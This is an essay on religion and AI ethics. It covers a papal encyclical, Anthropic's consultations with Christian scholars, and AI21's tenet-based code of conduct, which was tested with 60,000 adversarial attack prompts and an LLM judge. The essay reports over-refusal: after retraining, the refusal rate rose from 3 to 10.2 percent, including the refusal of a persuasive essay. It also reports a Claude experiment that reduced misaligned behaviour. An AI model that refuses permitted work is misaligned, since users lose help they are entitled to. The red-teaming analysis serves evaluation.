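Pope Leo XIV released his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, on May 25, 2026. Titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, it concerns the protection of the human person in the age of AI. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, the letter calls for AI to be "disarmed". Leo means that the technology should be freed from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern", not that people should reject it. He also argues that nobody should impose algorithmic power from above, opaquely and unilaterally.

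The pope's argument helps answer the objection about public reasons, because nobody has to believe in God to agree that owning the computers doesn't give a company the right to rule. It's also more specific than a general appeal to dignity, because people can use it to check who made a decision and whether those affected could see or contest it.

The encyclical's first institutional result was a Vatican commission on AI. Leo set it up the day after signing the encyclical, and it brings together seven Vatican institutions, according to *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* (2026), a commentary published the day the encyclical was released. The commentary also calls the Church the first major institution to offer ethical guidance for the AI era. That claim is wrong, because the Southern Baptists' ethics commission published a statement of principles in 2019, and the Vatican's own Pontifical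 Academy for Life helped produce the Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020. The Rome Call asked for a "duty of explanation" when algorithms make decisions, and IBM was among its first signatories.

### What Anthropic asked of the theologians

In 2023 Brenner had just read that Anthropic trains its chatbot Claude on a written "constitution". He asked who had made the constitution and where its rules came from, and told Huizinga that such a framework "shouldn't just be what bubbles up from big tech".

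Three years later the company invited members of his group to discuss it. Greg Cootsona, the group's executive director, spent March 30 and 31, 2026, at Anthropic's headquarters with fourteen other Christian scholars, several of them from AI and Faith. Participants' accounts don't mention Boettcher. In AI and Faith's *Near the Room Where it Happens*, Cootsona writes that staff admitted they couldn't answer the big questions themselves. The company wanted to know how people form good character and whether anything similar could work for Claude. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by Beliefnet (2026), the participants also discussed how Claude should treat grieving users, how it should regard being shut off, and whether it could be a "child of God".

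One of Cootsona's examples shows how hard it is to turn religious advice into training. Anthropic staff described an earlier discussion about users in such despair that they might harm themselves. A Catholic had suggested that Claude remind them that they are children of God and that repentance offers a way back. A Buddhist had answered that the problem is attachment and that there is no soul. Someone proposed training Claude to integrate both views, and Cootsona wondered how anyone could do that. Which answer helps might depend on the user's own beliefs, but a user in crisis may not have mentioned any.

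Participants came away convinced that Anthropic was sincere, though some had first suspected that it wanted political allies because it was fighting the US government over military uses of its technology. Brian Green, a Catholic ethicist at Santa Clara University who attended, told Scientific American that the meetings were not "ethics washing". He isn't neutral, however, since he had reviewed Claude's constitution and joined a court brief supporting Anthropic in that dispute, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *The Priest Inside Anthropic's A.I.* Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, thinks it may make more sense to judge such companies by their actions and the incentives behind them than by their sincerity.

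So far there is little to judge. Green recalled that people at the meeting he attended were unsure what to do with the information they now had. Bryan (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks Catholic voices to weigh in* that Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest and former technology executive who also attended, had contributed to revisions of Claude's constitution before the summit. Anthropic says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that it has consulted people from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups and that their ideas "might inform" Claude's constitution, values and tests. It doesn't intend to align Claude with any single tradition.

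The company does describe one experiment that came out of these talks. Scholars had pointed out that a mentor can act as an external conscience, so researchers gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude often used it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process, rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They don't yet know how much of the drop came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The pause, at least, is friction in the term's original sense, from design. But the scholars in that session worked on neuroscience and character formation, so the result supports Geraci's call for wider expertise more than a special role for religion.

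The terms of the meetings are harder to reconcile with the encyclical. Anthropic had guests sign nondisclosure agreements and keep key parts of many conversations confidential, according to a New York Times report that The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). The company also chooses whom to invite and which advice to follow. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, raises a more basic objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). He says such talks assume that companies will build these systems, when people should be asking whether to build them at all.

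Cootsona hopes AI and Faith will keep talking with Anthropic, but he doubts there is any single room where people make the decisions about AI. He writes that even if the company followed all of the group's advice, it isn't certain what that would mean.

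## What a technology insider can do between companies and faith communities

Greg Cootsona's doubt about what it would mean for Anthropic to follow religious advice raises what is partly an engineering problem. A theologian can say that a chatbot should treat a despairing user with compassion, but engineers need to know which replies count as compassionate before they can train a model to give them. Someone who knows both AI companies and faith communities could help turn moral commitments into rules that engineers can train a model to follow and test whether it does. They could also explain to religious communities how companies build AI products and who controls the answers.

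Boettcher's work since his doctorate has mostly been on rules. In the Beatrice Institute interview he said he was spending a lot of time with Responsible Innovation Labs, a nonprofit that works with startup founders and investors. They were writing guidelines to make startups think early about their business models, data and the biases in that data. The group launched a voluntary protocol in November 2023 alongside the US commerce secretary, and 35 investors signed on, according to Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023). The protocol covers risk and benefit forecasting, auditing and testing. Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* describes the planned protocol as an "accountability mechanism", but no startup has to adopt it, so any pressure would have to come from investors.

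A month later AI21, an Israeli company that sells AI to businesses, made Boettcher its Chief AI Policy Officer.

### Explaining who controls an answer

Boettcher kept talking to religious audiences after he joined AI21. He was a guest on *Faithful AI*, a podcast episode from AI and Faith about authority, digital spirituality and "the limitations of big tech religion". AI and Faith recommends the episode to clergy.

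The most useful thing an insider can tell a congregation is probably that an AI system's answer has at least three sources: the text the model learns from, the developer's further training, and a system message. The system message is a set of standing instructions that the business building an application can send to the model with every request.

Suppose a rabbi finds that a shop's chatbot gives poor answers about kosher food. If the shop's system message tells the model to avoid religion, the shop can change the message in an afternoon. If the cause is how the developer trained the model, only the developer can fix it for everyone. If little good text on the subject exists, the community can publish more, but that will help only models trained later.

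People who work in the industry can't always tell which of these is responsible. When Boettcher said that OpenAI was "quarantining" religion in ChatGPT, he was judging another company's product by its replies, as any user could.

### How AI21 turned principles into training

AI21's *Building a Code of Conduct for Enterprise AI*, which has no named author, is a good public example of the other task, although it isn't a religious document. The OECD's *Trustworthy AI for the enterprise*, dated December 18, 2024, is a first-person account of the same work. Boettcher almost certainly wrote it, because the writer develops AI at AI21 and sits on the OECD's expert group on AI risk and accountability, and Boettcher's OECD profile lists him as a contributor to the OECD's blog.

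AI21 started from the OECD's five principles for AI. One is that developers should respect human rights, democratic values and diversity, which is too broad to test directly. So the company broke four of the principles into 60 tenets, each describing one kind of output the model should refuse to produce. For example, the model should reject requests for content that challenges a person's right to vote. AI21 applied the fifth principle, accountability, to itself, reasoning that the company and its staff are responsible for what the model does.

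Testers then wrote 1,000 "attack prompts" for each tenet, 60,000 in all, to try to make the model break it. The OECD post credits this work to Haize Labs, an independent AI safety organisation. A second language model rated each response from 1, for no violation, to 10, for an extreme one. AI21 used the compliant responses as positive examples in training. Human evaluators reviewed the violations, and the company used them as negative examples in the next round. AI21 also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, to make sure that training it to refuse didn't make it less capable.

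The last step was a system message that summarises the code. It tells the model to warn the user and ask for clarification before refusing. Customers can edit it to add tenets or make the existing ones stricter or looser, without paying for new training.

AI21's researchers found that short rules about behaviour to avoid worked best in training. Most of the Ten Commandments would fit that format, but "love your neighbour" and much of what religions teach about forgiveness or hospitality would not. The system message includes some positive instructions, such as promoting well-being, but AI21 reports no separate scores for them.

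### What the scores hide

AI21 reports the results as mean scores for two models, Jamba 1.5 Mini and the bigger Jamba 1.5 Large. Lower is better.

| | Mini | Large | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tenets, after training | 5.449 | 5.906 | 6.000 |
| All tenets, with system message | 5.070 | 5.062 | 5.000 |
| Transparency tenets, after training | 5.951 | 6.152 | none of their own |
| Transparency tenets, with system message | 5.676 | 5.671 | none of their own |

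Both models met the first target and narrowly missed the second. The system message helped Large more than Mini, so the two performed almost equally with it.

A mean score near 5 is hard to interpret because a model that gives a mildly bad answer every time can have the same mean as one that refuses half the requests and complies almost fully with the rest. The second model is much more dangerous. Means for single tenets range from about 2 to about 8, so an organisation that cares about one tenet learns little from the overall mean. Because every test prompt was an attack, the scores don't show how often ordinary users would get a bad answer.

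The OECD post describes the scoring differently. It gives a scale from 0 to 10 and a single goal, an average of 5. It says that human reviewers received responses scoring 5 or higher, and that the cycle continued until no response scored above 5. If that were true of the 60,000 published tests, no overall mean could exceed 5, but all four do. The post may describe a smaller set of prompts used during training, or it may be wrong. Either way, a religious school comparing products would need the company's document, which contains the actual results.

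Boettcher later tried a stronger method, which changes the model itself. *Jamba 1.5a* (Boettcher, 2025) describes how AI21 and the safety company Enkrypt AI trained Mini on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On Enkrypt's tests, where lower is again better, the score for harmful output fell from 61.67 to 14.44 and toxicity from 13.64 to 2.73, but bias fell only from 87.86 to 81.65. Bias, the problem that Yasmin Ali's mosque worried about most, improved proportionally less than anything else Enkrypt measured. This is likely because a model can learn to refuse an obviously harmful request, but bias can appear in a polite answer to an innocent one.

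### Religion in the code

Two tenets of AI21's default code mention religion. One requires the model to refuse content that challenges a person's right to hold religious beliefs, and the other covers content that people could interpret as religious discrimination. AI21 credits industry standards bodies, think tanks and customers for the code, and cites no scripture, religious body or theologian.

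AI21's tenets are reasonable for a business product, and most believers would accept most of them. But religious readers might have noticed that AI21 tells its models not to present themselves as a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser and doesn't mention clergy. A chatbot like Father Justin might break the tenet against appearing human, but no tenet plainly covers a bot that admits to being an AI and still offers absolution.

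The model should also refuse content that "could be considered" divisive, antagonistic, accusatory or judgmental. This is a harder problem, because someone could consider much ordinary religious teaching to be one of these. In John's Gospel, Jesus says that nobody comes to the Father except through him. The prophet Amos accuses the rich of trampling on the poor. Muslims who teach that worshipping idols is a grave sin are judging a practice that other people hold sacred. The tenet protecting religious belief supports allowing such teaching, but AI21 doesn't say which tenet takes priority.

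The judge may make this worse. The template AI21 prints gives the judge the model's response and the tenet but not the user's request. If a student asks what a church teaches about hell and the model explains it, the judge can't tell whether the student asked for an explanation or a threat. AI21 says it uses several judge prompts, so others may include the request.

We don't know whether Jamba refuses to explain such teachings, because AI21's published tests couldn't detect it. A model that refused every request would score almost perfectly on the attack prompts. MMLU checks whether a model has lost knowledge, but a model that answers a multiple-choice question about Islam correctly may still refuse to discuss Islam with a user.

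Boettcher's 2025 paper gives some reason for concern about refusals. On Arena Hard, a general test of how well models carry out requests, the retrained model fully or partly refused 10.2 percent of prompts, up from 3 percent. It refused to write a persuasive essay accusing the Republican Party of hypocrisy over abortion and welfare. Boettcher presents this as a safe refusal, and a bank might well agree, but a Catholic college that teaches students to argue about abortion and poverty would probably call it a fault. Still, asking for a partisan essay is different from asking what Catholics believe, so this is only a hint. A better test would ask the model a few hundred ordinary questions about doctrine and count the refusals.

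Several other tenets closely match what Boettcher saw in 2020. AI21 tells its models not to imply that they have feelings, are conscious or are building a relationship with the user, which should discourage anthropomorphism. It also tells them not to suggest that they know more than humans, which should discourage deference. Any link to his research is an inference, because AI21 doesn't mention it, and the OECD principle on transparency, which says people should understand when they are dealing with AI, could have led to some of the same rules.

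His study may have influenced the tenets, but it also shows their limits. Participants anthropomorphized the devices, and some deferred to them, even though they knew he had built the simulation. Stopping a machine from claiming feelings or superior knowledge removes one cause of these reactions, but people can have them without any such claim. The transparency tenets, which include these two restrictions, also had the worst mean of the four groups for both models, even with the system message.

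### An invented rule for a religious school

Suppose a Muslim secondary school wants a homework assistant. Its teachers are happy for the assistant to explain Islam, but they believe a ruling on a pupil's own conduct should come from a qualified scholar who can ask about the circumstances. They might propose a tenet in AI21's style: "Reject requests to generate content that gives a pupil a religious ruling on his or her own conduct."

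The school would first have to decide what counts as a ruling. "Muslims fast during Ramadan" is general teaching, while "your fast today doesn't count" is a ruling. Suppose a pupil with asthma asks whether using an inhaler breaks the fast, which scholars disagree about. If the assistant gives only the stricter view, the pupil may take it as a ruling and leave the inhaler at home. If the assistant refuses to answer, the pupil may do the same to be safe. The school therefore needs an exception in which the assistant tells the pupil to keep using prescribed medicine and talk to a parent or the school nurse, then explains that scholars disagree and suggests asking the imam. A teacher who has been through a few Ramadans would think of this case, which an engineer might miss.

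Teachers could then write fifty test prompts from questions they have heard, and a language model could produce variations to bring the total to 1,000. They would also need a second set of questions that the assistant *should* answer, such as why Muslims fast, because otherwise an assistant that never discussed Islam would look safest.

The judge would need to see the pupil's question as well as the reply. Before trusting the judge, the school could have three teachers score the same hundred answers by hand. If the teachers agree with each other but not with the judge, the judge needs better instructions. If the teachers disagree with each other, the rule is unclear and the school has to settle what it means, which could be uncomfortable when families follow different schools of Islamic law.

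Somebody then has to choose a pass mark. Suppose the assistant scores a perfect 1 on 900 of the 1,000 prompts and gives a flat ruling, scoring 10, on the other 100. Its mean is 1.9, far better than AI21's target, although one question in ten got the kind of answer the school wanted to prevent. The school would do better to limit the share of rulings, perhaps to one in a hundred, and to set a separate limit on refusals of harmless questions. A single answer that discouraged a pupil from using medicine should count as a failure.

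A single school probably couldn't afford to retrain a model, so it would put the rule in the system message and rerun the tests. It shouldn't assume the message will work, since AI21's own message lowered Mini's mean by less than 0.4. A teacher would also have to read the failures and hear parents' complaints, and the school would need to say who can change the rule.

Someone like Boettcher could guide the school through all of this and write a much better tenet than the teachers' first attempt, but he couldn't decide for them whether the assistant may mention the stricter view of inhalers.

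### Whom the insider works for

In its code, AI21 accepts AI and Faith's premise that language models carry their makers' values, but concludes that customers should be able to see and change those values.

A policy officer at such a company works mainly for its customers. When AI21 (2023) announced Boettcher's appointment, co-chief executive Ori Goshen said his experience would help the company understand customers' needs. AI21's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a set of answers to a standard questionnaire, describes education and training for enterprise customers but none for the public. When asked whether it works with civil society and community groups on the UN's development goals, AI21 described its tenets but named no group.

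A religious school or hospital could still get its values into the product by buying it, but a small mosque with no budget couldn't. Customers can also loosen the code. If AI21's terms of use allow it, a business that wanted a flirtatious chatbot could remove the line about relationships from the system message. Boettcher's place on the OECD expert group gave him a way to exert influence that didn't depend on sales, but its members advise on policy and can't tell a company what to train.

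Boettcher has studied religion, but no church or mosque chose him as its representative, and he doesn't claim that one did. He grew up Catholic, didn't raise his children in the faith, and began studying world religions so that he could teach them about several. That background prepares him well to notice when a rule written with Christians in mind won't suit Buddhists. His 2025 paper on Jamba doesn't discuss religion.

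The job also depends on the company's finances. In May 2026 AI21 cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stopped selling its models as separate products, according to Calcalist's *AI21 cuts more than 60% of its workforce in major strategic overhaul*. It now concentrates on Maestro, a system that helps businesses get AI agents to work reliably and cheaply. Calcalist also reported that most of the remaining employees are developers and that people in nearly every other function lost their jobs. Co-founder Amnon Shashua has since left. Gilad (2026) counts four changes of business focus and describes a new product that Nvidia supports in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, an interview with the two remaining founders for the Israeli newspaper Globes.

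It is unclear whether Boettcher kept his post. His OECD profile lists him as Chief AI Policy Officer, but it is undated and may predate the layoffs. But the tenets, the judge's instructions and the system message are public, so a faith community could adapt them without help from him or AI21.
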